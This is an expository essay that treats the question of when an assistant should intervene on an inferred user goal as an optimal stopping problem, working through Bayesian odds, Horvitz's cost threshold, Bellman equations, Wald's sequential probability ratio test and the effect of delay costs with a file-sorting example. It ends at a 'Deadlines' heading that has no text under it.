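# Timing an assistant's intervention as an optimal stopping problem

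## The choice between intervening and watching longer

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory about when to act as observations arrive one after another. A house seller faces such a problem when deciding whether to take today's offer or wait for tomorrow's, as does a nurse watching a monitor for a change in a patient's pulse. The field grew out of Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on statistical tests that end as soon as there is enough data. According to Thomas Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* (2007), a 1952 paper by Snell then extended it to stopping problems that involve no statistical test.

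Deciding when to help is an optimal stopping problem. An assistant, which may be a computer program, a robot or a person, works for a principal, the person or organisation whose goal it serves. Often the assistant cannot observe that goal and has to infer it from what the principal does. At each step it can keep watching or intervene, which means doing anything that changes the course of events, such as helping, finishing a task, warning or interrupting. Intervening early means acting on weak evidence and perhaps doing the wrong thing, but if the assistant waits for better evidence, its help may come too late to matter.

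Designers of AI assistants now describe a similar choice between intervening and watching longer. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) calls the timing of assistance, when the user's intentions are uncertain, a central challenge for systems that share control with people. The assistant described in *PASK* (2026) reads a stream of messages and, after each one, chooses between silence, a quick explanation and full assistance. *Vision* (2026) proposes more options for future assistants, including suggesting an action without carrying it out, asking a question and continuing to observe. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) make the link to stopping theory explicit in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, noting that an assistant that can override a chess player only once, and must decide when as the game unfolds, faces a standard optimal stopping problem.

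### Keep or remove

For example, suppose a person is sorting a folder of files by copying each one into a new set of folders. The person wants the originals either kept as a backup or removed to free space, but has not told the assistant which. The two goals are equally likely at first. Each move the person makes then points to the true goal with probability 2/3 and to the other goal with probability 1/3. Dragging an original towards the bin might point to removal, and renaming an original to match its copy might point to keeping. After any move, the assistant can finish the job by keeping or removing the originals, or it can watch one more move.

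The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the principal's possible goals. Bayes' rule updates it after each observation, and with two goals the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one goal than under the other. A move that points to removal has probability 2/3 if the person wants removal and 1/3 if the person wants the originals kept, so its ratio is 2 and it doubles the odds for removal. A move that points to keeping halves them. Call the number of moves pointing to removal, minus the number pointing to keeping, the net evidence n. The odds start at 1, so after any run of moves

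odds for removal = 2ⁿ, and belief in removal b = 2ⁿ / (1 + 2ⁿ)

| Net evidence n | Odds for removal | Belief in removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |

Negative values of n give the same figures for keeping. The assistant's confidence depends only on the difference between the number of moves that point to removal and the number that point to keeping. Two moves that both point to removal therefore leave it exactly as confident as eight moves, five that point to removal and three that point to keeping.

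The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the same update. It starts with equal probabilities for a person's possible goals and revises them after every action it sees. Because a person can pursue one goal in several ways, the robot averages the probability of an action over a set of possible strategies for that goal. The 2/3 in the file example stands in for such an average. In situations where people with different goals would do nearly the same thing, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and an observer learns almost nothing by watching.

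### A threshold from two kinds of error

The classic answer to how confident a software assistant should be before it acts came from Microsoft Research's Lumière project in the 1990s, which built a prototype that watched people work in Excel and computed probabilities for what help they needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the studies behind the prototype, in which experts in a separate room watched a user's screen and typed advice without knowing the user's task. The experts could work out people's goals, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes recognition came as an "Aha!" after a period of confusion. Bad advice did considerable harm, because users took it seriously and went off course following it.

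The Lumière prototype used clues such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause, or a command that the user immediately undid. When the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold, which the user could adjust, the prototype opened a small window with suggestions. Microsoft based the Office Assistant in Office 97 on Lumière but left this feature out, so the assistant offered the results of its inference only to users who asked for help.

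Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), set out where such a threshold should lie. His test case was LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. There are four possible outcomes, since the user either has the goal G or does not, and the program either takes the action A or does not. Give each a utility, with ¬ for "not", and let p be the probability of the goal. Then

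expected utility of acting = p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)

expected utility of not acting = p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

Two differences settle the matter. The cost of a false alarm, F = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), is what the user loses when the program acts unasked and unwanted. The cost of missed help, M = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), is what the user loses when the program stays quiet and should not have. Acting is better when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, that is, when p exceeds

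p* = F / (F + M)

Suppose an unwanted calendar window does the user 1 unit of harm and the lack of a wanted one does 3. Then the threshold p* is 1/4, and the program should open the calendar on fairly weak evidence. If the user is deep in other work and the interruption does 9 units of harm, p* rises to 3/4. Horvitz discusses such shifts, including how the threshold falls when a user in a hurry loses more from missing help. He adds the option of asking the user, which splits the threshold into two.

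Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) still use a version of this formula in *PRISM*. Their assistant speaks up when the probability that the user would accept its offer reaches F / (F + qM), where q is the probability that the user needs help. When q is 1, this threshold equals Horvitz's p*. On ProactiveBench, a benchmark of recorded coding, writing and everyday activity, their trained model had a false-alarm rate of 22.9 per cent, against 50.2 per cent for an earlier assistant. The formula probably explains only part of this improvement, because a threshold derived from costs needs trustworthy probabilities. When Fu and colleagues tested thresholds alone on badly calibrated estimates (probabilities that do not match how often things happen), a fixed cut-off computed from the costs scored 46.8 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, while a plain cut-off at 0.5 scored 80.7.

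In the file example, let R be the loss if the assistant removes originals that the person wanted kept, and K the loss if it keeps originals that the person wanted removed. Finishing as "remove" has an expected loss of (1 − b)R and finishing as "keep" has an expected loss of bK, so "remove" is better when b exceeds R / (R + K), which is p* again. If both losses equal L, the threshold is 1/2, and a single move pointing to removal raises b above it. An assistant that followed the rule would finish the job after one move and be wrong one time in three.

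The derivation of p* leaves out the possibility of learning more. It compares acting now with not acting, and values not acting as if the matter ended there. Horvitz and Rutledge observed in 1991, in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, that "a computational agent rarely is forced to act immediately". Repeating the test after every event, as Lumière in effect did, does not fix this. The assistant stays quiet while p is below p*, but it still acts as soon as p exceeds p*, even if waiting for the next observation would do little harm and might well reverse the decision.

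LookOut, from Horvitz's group, delayed its offers according to the length of the email, so that people could finish reading. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel weighed the disruption of interrupting a computer user now against the expected loss from letting the user discover a message later. Both systems delay in order to interrupt at a better moment, and neither calculation treats waiting as a way to learn what the user wants. The medical program Protos, which Horvitz and Rutledge describe, comes closer because it compared the value of recommending a treatment immediately with the value of recommending one after further computation. But Protos computed on symptoms already reported, and its comparison assumed that it would act after one more increment of computation.

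### The value of another look

At the start of the file example, the odds are even, so either finish has an expected loss of L/2. Suppose the assistant watches one move and then finishes the job the way that move suggests. It will be wrong one time in three, for an expected loss of L/3. If c is the loss from watching for one more step, watching first is better when c + L/3 < L/2, or c < L/6. The threshold p* can't show this because it only compares the two finishes, which are equally good at even odds.

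The general tool is a stopping rule, which uses only the observations so far to determine whether to stop watching and act. Ferguson separates this rule from the choice of what to do after stopping. Once the assistant has stopped, it should pick the finish with the smaller expected loss, which p* still correctly identifies, but deciding when to stop requires a different calculation.

That calculation works with the continuation value: the expected result of watching one more step and deciding optimally from then on. Here results are losses, so lower is better. In words, the least loss the assistant can expect from its present belief is the smallest of three numbers, namely the expected loss from finishing as "keep", the expected loss from finishing as "remove", and the continuation value. In symbols,

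V(b) = min { bK, (1 − b)R, C(b) }

C(b) = c + E[V(b′)]

where b′ is the belief after the next move and E is the average over what that move might be. This is a Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who developed the method of dynamic programming in the 1950s. In the file example the average has only two terms. The next move points to removal with probability (1 + b)/3, which takes the belief up to 2b/(1 + b); otherwise the belief drops to b/(2 − b).

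The equation defines V in terms of itself. QuantEcon's lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, which treats a problem of the same form, starts from the guess that continuing costs nothing, computes the right-hand side, substitutes the result back in, and repeats until the values converge. The solution has two cut-offs. The assistant stops and makes one choice below the lower cut-off, stops and makes the other choice above the upper one, and keeps watching in between. The static threshold lies inside the watching region whenever there is one. With both losses at 25 and a cost of 1.25 per observation, QuantEcon finds cut-offs of about 0.26 and 0.79, where the static rule has a single threshold of 0.5. If the cost per observation is high enough, the watching region disappears and the static rule is correct.

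The equation looks more than one step ahead, which matters because a single move may be unable to improve the decision. In the file example with equal losses and net evidence of 1, the belief in removal is 2/3 and finishing now has an expected loss of L/3. The next move either points to removal, with probability 5/9, and raises the belief to 4/5, or points to keeping, with probability 4/9, and lowers it to 1/2. If the assistant must finish after that move, its expected loss is 5/9 × L/5 + 4/9 × L/2 = L/3, the same as finishing now. Watching one more move has no value here because no single move can make "keep" the better choice. At most, it makes the two choices equally good.

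In a slightly longer plan, the assistant watches one move and finishes as "remove" if that move points to removal. Otherwise it watches one more move and finishes as that second move indicates. This reduces the expected loss from mistakes to 7L/27, against 9L/27 for finishing at once. The plan takes 13/9 moves on average, so it is worth following when c is below 2L/39, or about 5 per cent of L. An assistant that looked only one step ahead would finish at once, however small c was.

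Waiting can be valuable even though it does not change the belief the assistant expects to hold. The average belief after the next move is 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the assistant's starting belief. But the move will shift the belief either up to 4/5 or down to 1/2, and the assistant can then choose differently in each case. The value of keeping a choice open while information is still to come is called option value. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) compares this to options on a stock, which have value even when nobody expects the stock price to rise.

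### What the simplest model assumes

All these results rest on five simplifications. The first is that the goal does not change while the assistant watches. If somebody decides halfway through the sorting to keep the originals after all, the earlier moves become misleading, but the count of net evidence still includes them. For office software, the Lumière researchers instead treated goals as changing over time and gave older evidence less weight, in some cases with a half-life measured in the number of subsequent actions.

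The assistant must also know its observation model, which here means knowing that each move is right with probability 2/3. If the moves were actually no better than coin tosses, net evidence would still sometimes reach 2 or 3 by chance, and the assistant would mistakenly become 80 or 89 per cent confident.

The model also assumes that the moves are independent given the goal, so that each is a fresh piece of evidence. Ten files dragged to the bin in one gesture express one decision, but an assistant that counted ten moves would arrive at odds of 1,024 to 1. Shaikh, whose model makes the same assumption about the signals of a language model at work, calls it an idealisation. Ferguson stresses that in problems of this type the independence holds only with the goal given. To an assistant that does not know the goal, the moves are related, which is why it can learn from watching. After one move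 pointing to removal, the chance that the next will agree rises from 1/2 to 5/9.

The fourth simplification is that the assistant intervenes only once, finishing the job and ending the problem. Real assistants can help a little, look at the result and help again, so the value of one intervention depends on those that may follow. Narayanan and colleagues face this difficulty when they allow more than one override in a chess game, and they resort to an approximation. The fuller treatment is a decision process with a hidden goal, in which watching is one of many actions.

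Finally, the model assumes that the principal acts as if nobody were watching. The Lumière studies showed how easily this assumption fails once an assistant starts to offer advice. Users who received a wrong suggestion often began trying the feature it mentioned. The experts advising them took this as a sign that they had guessed the goal correctly, and gave more advice of the same kind.

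## How much evidence is enough: the sequential probability ratio test

Under the assumptions of the file example, the best stopping rule for two possible goals is for the assistant to watch until the accumulated likelihood ratio crosses an upper or a lower limit, then act on the goal the evidence favours. Statisticians call this procedure the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT.

The test grew out of a wartime complaint about wasted firings. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard method fixed the number of firings, perhaps 1,000, in advance. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that a seasoned ordnance officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, analysts at Columbia University, worked on the problem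 and then took it to Abraham Wald, who published his solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

### How the test works

Wald's test decides between two hypotheses about the source of a stream of observations. In the file example, the hypotheses are that the person wants the originals removed and that the person wants them kept. Adding is easier than multiplying likelihood ratios, so the usual form of the test keeps a running sum of their logarithms:

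S = log(ratio for move 1) + log(ratio for move 2) + …

The test has an upper limit A, which is greater than 1, and a lower limit B, which lies between 0 and 1. After each move:

- if S is at or above log A, the assistant stops and finishes as "remove";
- if S is at or below log B, the assistant stops and finishes as "keep";
- otherwise, it watches another move.

With logarithms to base 2, a move pointing to removal adds 1 to the sum S and a move pointing to keeping subtracts 1, so S equals the net evidence n. Limits of A = 16 and B = 1/16 correspond to net evidence of 4 and −4. Suppose the first six moves point to removal, removal, keeping, removal, removal and removal. Net evidence goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the assistant finishes the job after the sixth move.

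One move in three points the wrong way, so the net evidence fluctuates, but on average it drifts towards the true goal by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per move. Wald showed that such a sum is certain to reach one of the limits eventually.

### Limits from error rates

To set the limits, Wald asked how often the user of the test could tolerate each kind of mistake. In the file example, let α be the probability of finishing as "remove" when the person wants the originals kept, and β the probability of finishing as "keep" when the person wants them removed. Wald's recommended limits are

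A ≈ (1 − β) / α and B ≈ β / (1 − α)

Wald's formulas follow from the probabilities of the runs of moves that end at each limit. Every run that ends at the upper limit is at least A times as probable if the person wants removal as if they want keeping. The same therefore holds for the total probability of these runs, which is 1 − β if the person wants removal and α if they want keeping, so 1 − β ≥ Aα. The same argument at the lower limit gives β ≤ B(1 − α). If the ratio always lands exactly on a limit, both inequalities become equalities, and rearranging them gives the formulas. Tolerated error rates of 1/17 each, or 5.9 per cent, give A = 16 and B = 1/16, so the assistant should stop at net evidence of ±4.

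The formulas are only approximate when the ratio can jump past a limit, which statisticians call overshoot. In the file example the ratio is always a power of 2. If the tolerated error rates are 5 per cent each, the upper limit is 19, so the assistant has to keep watching until the ratio reaches 32. Its error rate is then 3.0 per cent, which means it has watched longer than necessary. Overshoot had a similar effect in a QuantEcon simulation, where a test with targets of 5 and 10 per cent had error rates of 1.2 and 2.2 per cent.

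Overshoot can also push one of the error rates above its target. Suppose the assistant is allowed to wrongly remove files 10 per cent of the time and wrongly keep them 22 per cent of the time. Wald's limits are then 7.8 and 0.244, and the nearest powers of 2 beyond them are 8 and 1/8. With those limits both error rates are 11.1 per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent allowed for wrong removals. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's formulas guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β. They note that widely used software applies these limits anyway.

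Limits of 1/α and β keep both error rates within their targets but require more observations. In the example just given, the limits are 16 and 1/8, and the error rates are 5.5 per cent for wrong removal and 11.8 per cent for wrong keeping. Fischer and Ramdas reduce the number of extra observations by capping the ratio at the upper limit and using the slack to give each new observation a little more weight. In their simulations, this version met both targets and still needed fewer observations than the test with Wald's approximate limits. They recommend the ordinary test wherever someone can calculate the exact limits, as in the file example.

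### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald suspected that no other test could match the SPRT's accuracy with less data, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. If another test of the same two hypotheses has error rates that are both no higher than the SPRT's, it needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

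An MIT lecture text, *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), calls this result "unexpectedly strong". With two hypotheses, the SPRT has the lowest average time for both groups at once, so an assistant cannot spend less time on people who want removal by spending more on people who want to keep their files. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2025) covers the special case of symmetric two-valued observations, which includes the file example.

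The theorem assumes that the observations are independent given the goal and that one of the two hypotheses describes them correctly. Tartakovsky (2024) warns that the test may perform poorly when neither does. The theorem also concerns the average number of observations, so an individual run can still be long.

### Limits from losses and the cost of watching

Wald's approach leaves open which error rates an assistant should aim for. A rate of 5 per cent may be far too high for some mistakes and needlessly strict for others. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, started instead from the cost of a wrong action and the cost of each observation, and derived the stopping rule that minimises the total. The error rates, which Wald had taken as given, follow from this rule. They treated choices among any number of actions and gave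 explicit solutions for two actions when every observation costs the same. They worked backwards from the last possible observation, a method that anticipated the Bellman equation of the previous section.

The solution again has two cut-offs, and the assistant watches at every belief between them. There can be no gap in this range, so if watching is worthwhile at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, it is also worthwhile at 0.5. This follows from how a plan's expected loss depends on the belief. A complete plan lists what the assistant will do after every possible run of moves. It has one expected loss if the person wants removal and another if the person wants keeping. At belief b, its overall expected loss is b times the first plus (1 − b) times the second, so a graph of the loss against b is a straight line.

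Finishing at once as "keep" is such a plan. Its line starts at zero when b = 0, because the assistant is then certain to be right, and rises to K, the loss from wrongly keeping the originals, when b = 1. Any plan that begins by watching has a loss of at least c whatever the person wants, so its line starts above the line for "keep". Two straight lines cross at most once, so a watching plan that is better than "keep" at some belief in removal is also better at every higher belief. So "keep" beats all the watching plans from b = 0 up to a single cut-off, and not above it. By the same argument from the other end, "remove" beats all the watching plans from a second cut-off up to b = 1. Watching is therefore best either on a single interval between the cut-offs or nowhere. QuantEcon proves the same result from the curvature of the continuation value.

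The cut-offs also stay the same over time. After ten moves, the assistant can't undo the delay so far. As long as the penalty per move is constant, what it can expect from acting or waiting depends only on its current belief.

Belief in removal rises with the likelihood ratio, so each cut-off on belief corresponds to a limit on the likelihood ratio, equal to the odds at the cut-off divided by the starting odds. With even starting odds, QuantEcon's cut-offs of 0.256 and 0.794 become limits of 0.34 and 3.85. The rule that minimises expected loss is therefore an SPRT.

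Wald and Wolfowitz used this connection in the opposite direction to prove their theorem. They showed that, for any starting probabilities of the two hypotheses, every SPRT minimises the expected total loss for some choice of losses and cost per observation. Suppose a rival test had error rates no higher than the SPRT's and a shorter average wait, weighted across the hypotheses by their starting probabilities. Its expected total loss would be smaller than the SPRT's, which is impossible. Because the starting probabilities can put nearly all the weight on either hypothesis, the rival can't have a shorter average wait under either one.

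### The file example with a loss of 100 and a delay cost of 1

Suppose that a wrong finish carries a loss of 100, whichever way it is wrong, and that each move the assistant watches adds a loss of 1. Unequal losses for the two errors, or a different loss per move, would change the answer but not the method. Because the two errors carry equal losses and the odds start even, the two limits must be the same distance from zero, at net evidence of k and −k, so we only need to find the best k.

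When the assistant stops, its belief in the goal it has chosen is 2ᵏ / (1 + 2ᵏ), so

probability of a wrong finish = 1 / (1 + 2ᵏ)

The average number of moves follows from Wald's identity: the average of a sum at the moment of stopping equals the average number of terms multiplied by the average size of a term. Measured towards the true goal, the net evidence at stopping is k if the assistant is right and −k if it is wrong, which averages k(2ᵏ − 1) / (2ᵏ + 1). Each move contributes 1/3 on average. Dividing by 1/3 gives

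average number of moves = 3k(2ᵏ − 1) / (2ᵏ + 1)

The total expected cost is 100 times the probability of a wrong finish, plus the average number of moves.

| Limit k | Belief when stopping | Wrong finishes | Average moves | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1.0 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 3.6 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 10.6 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 14.1 | 17.1 |

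The best limit is k = 4, which means the assistant finishes the job when its belief in one of the goals reaches 94.1 per cent. This takes 10.6 moves on average. The rule based on Horvitz's static threshold corresponds to k = 1. Under that rule, the assistant finishes the job after a single move, and the loss is about twice as large.

The table also shows why the assistant should not wait for more certainty. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 adds 3.6 moves on average and reduces the expected loss from mistakes by 5.2. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds another 3.5 moves but reduces that loss by only 2.9. Each further step roughly halves the error rate, so each reduces the loss by less than the step before.

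An assistant that fixed the number of moves in advance and then went with the majority would have an error rate of 6.5 per cent with 19 moves and 5.6 per cent with 21. The SPRT reaches 5.9 per cent with about half as many moves on average, because it can stop early when the evidence is lopsided. About one run in five ends after four moves, the fewest possible, and just over half end within eight, but about 9 per cent last longer than 21.

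Comparing the two at equal error rates is slightly unfair to the fixed plan, because 21 moves is more than the optimal number at these costs. The best fixed number is 11, which gives an error rate of 12.2 per cent and a total cost of 23.2. The SPRT uses about the same number of moves on average, with half the error rate.

The starting probabilities also matter, and they can make Wald's approach and the Bayesian one disagree. Suppose the assistant knew from earlier jobs that four people in five want their originals removed. The cut-offs on belief depend only on the losses and the delay cost, so it should still stop at 94.1 per cent. But the odds now start at 4 to 1, so net evidence of 2 is enough to decide on "remove", while "keep" requires −6. The assistant watches 7.0 moves on average and is still wrong 5.9 per cent of the time, but its mistakes fall mainly on the minority. It wrongly removes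 files for 24.7 per cent of the people who want to keep them, and makes the opposite mistake with only 1.2 per cent of the others. A designer who wanted to protect both groups equally would set the two error rates separately, as Wald did, and accept a longer average wait.

A programmer can implement either version with a counter and two comparisons. An AI agent may not follow such a rule on its own, even when it judges the evidence correctly. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied tool-using agents built on small language models (7 to 8 billion parameters) in tests where some searches returned useless results. The agents recognised these results as useless but rarely stopped because of them. Telling them the stopping rule or showing them a running count made little difference, except that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, partly followed the stated rule. The paper recommends that the surrounding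 software read the agent's judgments, count them and enforce the stop.

### More than two goals

People sorting files may want to do something other than keep or remove the originals, such as move them to an archive. A single likelihood ratio can't compare three or more possible goals, so statisticians have extended the SPRT in two main ways.

Baum and Veeravalli proposed a Bayesian extension in 1994. The assistant updates its belief in each goal and stops when one belief passes a threshold. *Asymptotic efficiency of a sequential multihypothesis test* (Veeravalli and Baum, 1995) generalised the test to cases where some mistakes are worse than others. Armitage's older extension (1950) runs a separate SPRT for each pair of goals and stops when one goal has been accepted over each of the others. Three goals need three tests, and ten goals need 45.

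The two extensions can stop at different times. Suppose the three goals are equally likely at first, and the moves so far are 16 times as probable under removal as under keeping or under archiving. Armitage's test stops if every pairwise limit is 16. But the belief in removal is only 16/18, or 88.9 per cent, because the other two goals together have a probability of 2/18. An assistant that waits for a belief of 94.1 per cent would need the moves to be 32 times as probable under removal as under each of the others.

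Neither extension has the exact optimality of the two-goal test. Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (1999), in *Multihypothesis sequential probability ratio tests*, studied one test motivated by Bayesian arguments and another based on likelihood ratios. They proved that both are asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of their average number of observations to the smallest possible average approaches one as the tolerated risk of error approaches zero. The result also holds for some observations that are correlated or whose distribution changes over time. *Sequential Multiple Testing* (2026) describes a sharper result for Armitage's test. With well-chosen limits, the difference between its average number of observations and the minimum approaches zero, at least among tests in which every kind of error becomes rare.

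An assistant that accepts a 6 per cent error rate is far from that limiting case, so the tests' performance at ordinary error rates matters. In *A Numerical Approach to Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing for Bernoulli Model*, Novikov (2022) considered observations with two outcomes and three hypotheses, under which the probability of a "success" was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. He compared Armitage's test with the test that minimises the average number of observations over the three hypotheses, after matching their error rates. For error rates from 10 per cent down to 0.05 per cent, the average number of observations differed by less than 5 per cent between the two tests under every hypothesis.

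The gap was much larger when Novikov put 98 per cent of the weight on one hypothesis. The best test then needed 101 observations on average when that hypothesis was true, against 134 for Armitage's test. In the unlikely case that the success probability was 0.3, however, the best test needed 320 observations against 140 for Armitage's. On a weighted average over all three hypotheses, Armitage's test took nearly 29 per cent longer.

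These figures show what the assistant loses when it must consider more than two goals. One test is quickest for everybody when there are two goals, but with three, a test can save time on people with a common goal by taking longer over people with rare ones, so the best test depends on how much weight each group gets. Novikov knew of no direct generalisation of the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem and doubted that one exists, because a test that was quickest under every hypothesis would have to be the best test for every possible weighting. He had not yet found a formal counterexample.

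Asymptotic formulas also predict poorly how long the assistant will need to watch. With limits set for a 1 per cent error rate, Novikov found that Armitage's test took 16 per cent longer than the formula predicts when the success probability was 0.3 or 0.5, and 63 per cent longer when it was 0.4. The middle hypothesis has a close alternative on each side, and the test must rule out both. A designer who estimates the delay with such a formula would probably underestimate it most for goals that resemble several others.

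The exact Bayesian solution exists for any number of goals, but it is harder to compute with more of them. The argument about straight lines carries over, with planes in place of lines, so the beliefs at which the assistant should settle on a given goal still form a region without holes or dents. The remaining beliefs form the watching region, which can have a complicated shape. With ten goals, a belief consists of nine independent numbers, and working backwards over all of them quickly becomes impractical. *A class of sequential multi-hypothesis tests* (2024) offers rules that avoid this backward calculation and reports that they performed very well in numerical comparisons with the optimal test and Armitage's.

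Another way around the difficulty is to test only two hypotheses. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) does this to decide when a language model that answers the same prompt many times should stop sampling and accept the most common answer. Even with dozens of different answers, the procedure tests only whether the current leader's probability is at some value above one half or some value below it. If the evidence reaches the upper limit, the procedure returns the leader. If the evidence reaches the lower limit, the procedure rejects the leader and resets the evidence to zero. An assistant with a long list of possible goals could test its leading guess in the same way. However, Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem applies to two hypotheses fixed before the first observation, and here the hypotheses change if the leader changes during a run.

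## How the cost of delay moves the stopping point

The best limits in the file example were net evidence of ±4, given a loss of 100 for a wrong finish and a delay cost of 1 per move. A different delay cost would give different limits, and this cost can arise in three ways.

The simplest cost of delay is a constant amount per step. For example, the unsorted originals might take up storage that the person pays for by the hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies a constant cost to every period an AI agent's task waits, whether the agent is still searching for an answer or has asked a human. Help can also lose value gradually because the principal keeps working. Someone sorting files deals with some of the originals while the assistant watches, which leaves less for the assistant to do. Finally, help may become useless after a deadline or a chance event, such as the person closing the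 laptop and leaving for the airport.

### A constant cost per move

If each move costs c, the formula from the previous section becomes

total expected cost = 100 / (1 + 2ᵏ) + c × 3k(2ᵏ − 1) / (2ᵏ + 1)

where k is the net evidence at which the assistant stops. The best k for five delay costs is as follows.

| Delay cost per move | Best limit k | Belief when acting | Average moves | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
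| 1 | 4 | 94.1% | 10.6 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 88.9% | 7.0 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 80.0% | 3.6 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 66.7% | 1.0 | 43.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0 |

The limit changes in steps because net evidence is a whole number. A limit of 4 is best for delay costs between about 0.8 and 1.5, a limit of 3 up to 2.6, a limit of 2 up to 5.1, and a limit of 1 up to 16.7.

If the cost of delay is above 16.7 per move, the assistant should act without watching. The earlier calculation showed that watching the first move saves one sixth of the loss from a wrong finish, and longer plans save less per move. For instance, watching until net evidence reaches ±2 saves 30 but takes 3.6 moves on average, which is 8.3 per move. So if watching the first move isn't worth the cost, longer plans aren't either, and the assistant does best to pick a finish at random and be wrong half the time.

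Acting on weak evidence can be right when delay is costly. At a delay cost of 10, an assistant that acts after one move is wrong one time in three, and its total expected cost is 43.3. If it waited until it was 94.1 per cent confident, it would be wrong only one time in 17, but its total expected cost would be 111.8, which is more than it would lose by acting immediately and always being wrong.

A designer who has to guess the delay cost should worry more about guessing too low. Suppose the true cost is 5 and the designer assumes 1. The assistant then waits for net evidence of 4, and its total cost is 58.8, about 21 more than the 38.0 it would have with the best limit. Acting at once would give a total of 50. If the true cost is 1 and the designer assumes 5, the total is 23.6, about 7 more than the lowest possible total of 16.5.

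The direction of the effect holds beyond this example. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which studies when to raise an alarm that a dialogue or an AI agent's run is heading for failure, proves that giving more weight to delay can only enlarge the set of situations in which stopping at once is best. On any given run, the alarm therefore comes no later than it would with less weight on delay. The proof assumes that delay costs are additive, but it doesn't require the evidence to be reducible to a single belief or the best rule to be a threshold.

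### Where the value of waiting comes from

Watching can be worth the delay even though, on average, it leaves the assistant's belief unchanged. The earlier calculation showed this for one move at net evidence of 1, and Bayes' rule makes it true in general. If the assistant expected its belief to rise, it would already have reason to raise it. When the current belief in removal is b, the belief after a given move is b × P(move if removal) / P(move). The average belief after the next move is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its P(move). The P(move) terms cancel, leaving b times the sum of the probabilities of all moves if the person wants removal. That sum is 1, so the average is b, which makes the belief a martingale.

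The same holds for a long plan. Suppose the assistant has seen one move pointing to removal, so its belief is 2/3, and it plans to watch until net evidence reaches 4 or −4. It will end with a belief in removal of either 16/17 or 1/17. Weighted by their probabilities, these must average 2/3, so the probability of ending at 4 is 31/45, or 69 per cent.

In that 69 per cent of runs, the assistant removes the originals, as it would have done immediately, though with more confidence. The whole gain comes from the other 31 per cent, in which the evidence reverses and the assistant keeps the originals. Waiting cuts its error rate in those runs from 94.1 per cent to 5.9 per cent. This reduction of 88.2 points in 31.1 per cent of runs lowers the expected loss by 27.5, which is the difference between 33.3 for finishing at once and 5.9 for finishing at ±4.

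Information is valuable to the assistant only to the extent that it might change what the assistant does. If both readings of the evidence led to the same finish, or if the two finishes were equally harmless, the assistant would gain nothing by watching, however uncertain it was about the person's goal.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

From net evidence of 1, reaching ±4 takes 9.6 more moves on average. At a delay cost of 1, the expected total for watching is therefore 5.9 + 9.6, or about 15.5. The expected total for finishing at once is 33.3, so watching is clearly better.

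An assistant that compares finishing now with finishing after one more move would miss this. After any single move, keeping is still not the better choice, so the expected loss stays at 33.3 and the assistant finishes at once, however small the penalty for the move.

This comparison is called the one-stage look-ahead rule, or the myopic rule. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook, explains that the rule can err only by stopping too early. If one more step is worth its cost, continuing is right because at least one plan is better than stopping. But a longer plan may be worth its cost even when a single step isn't.

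The rule is optimal when a problem is monotone, meaning that once the rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met whatever is observed next. Ferguson proves this for problems with a last step and extends it to those without one, provided that a sufficiently distant last step would make almost no difference. The file example is not monotone at a delay cost of 1. The condition is met at net evidence of 1, but a move that points to keeping the file brings the evidence back to 0, where the rule is to keep watching. At a delay cost of 20, the condition is met at every level of evidence, so the problem is monotone and acting without watching is optimal, as in the table.

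Looking two steps ahead is better but may also not be enough, because the benefit of a long run of observations can be missed when they are valued one or two at a time. Ferguson gives the example of estimating the average of a random count, where each observation has a tiny cost. With his numbers, looking either one or two steps ahead leads to stopping before the first observation. But taking one observation, and then deciding whether to go on to the forty-first, has a lower expected cost than stopping immediately.

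### Deadlines

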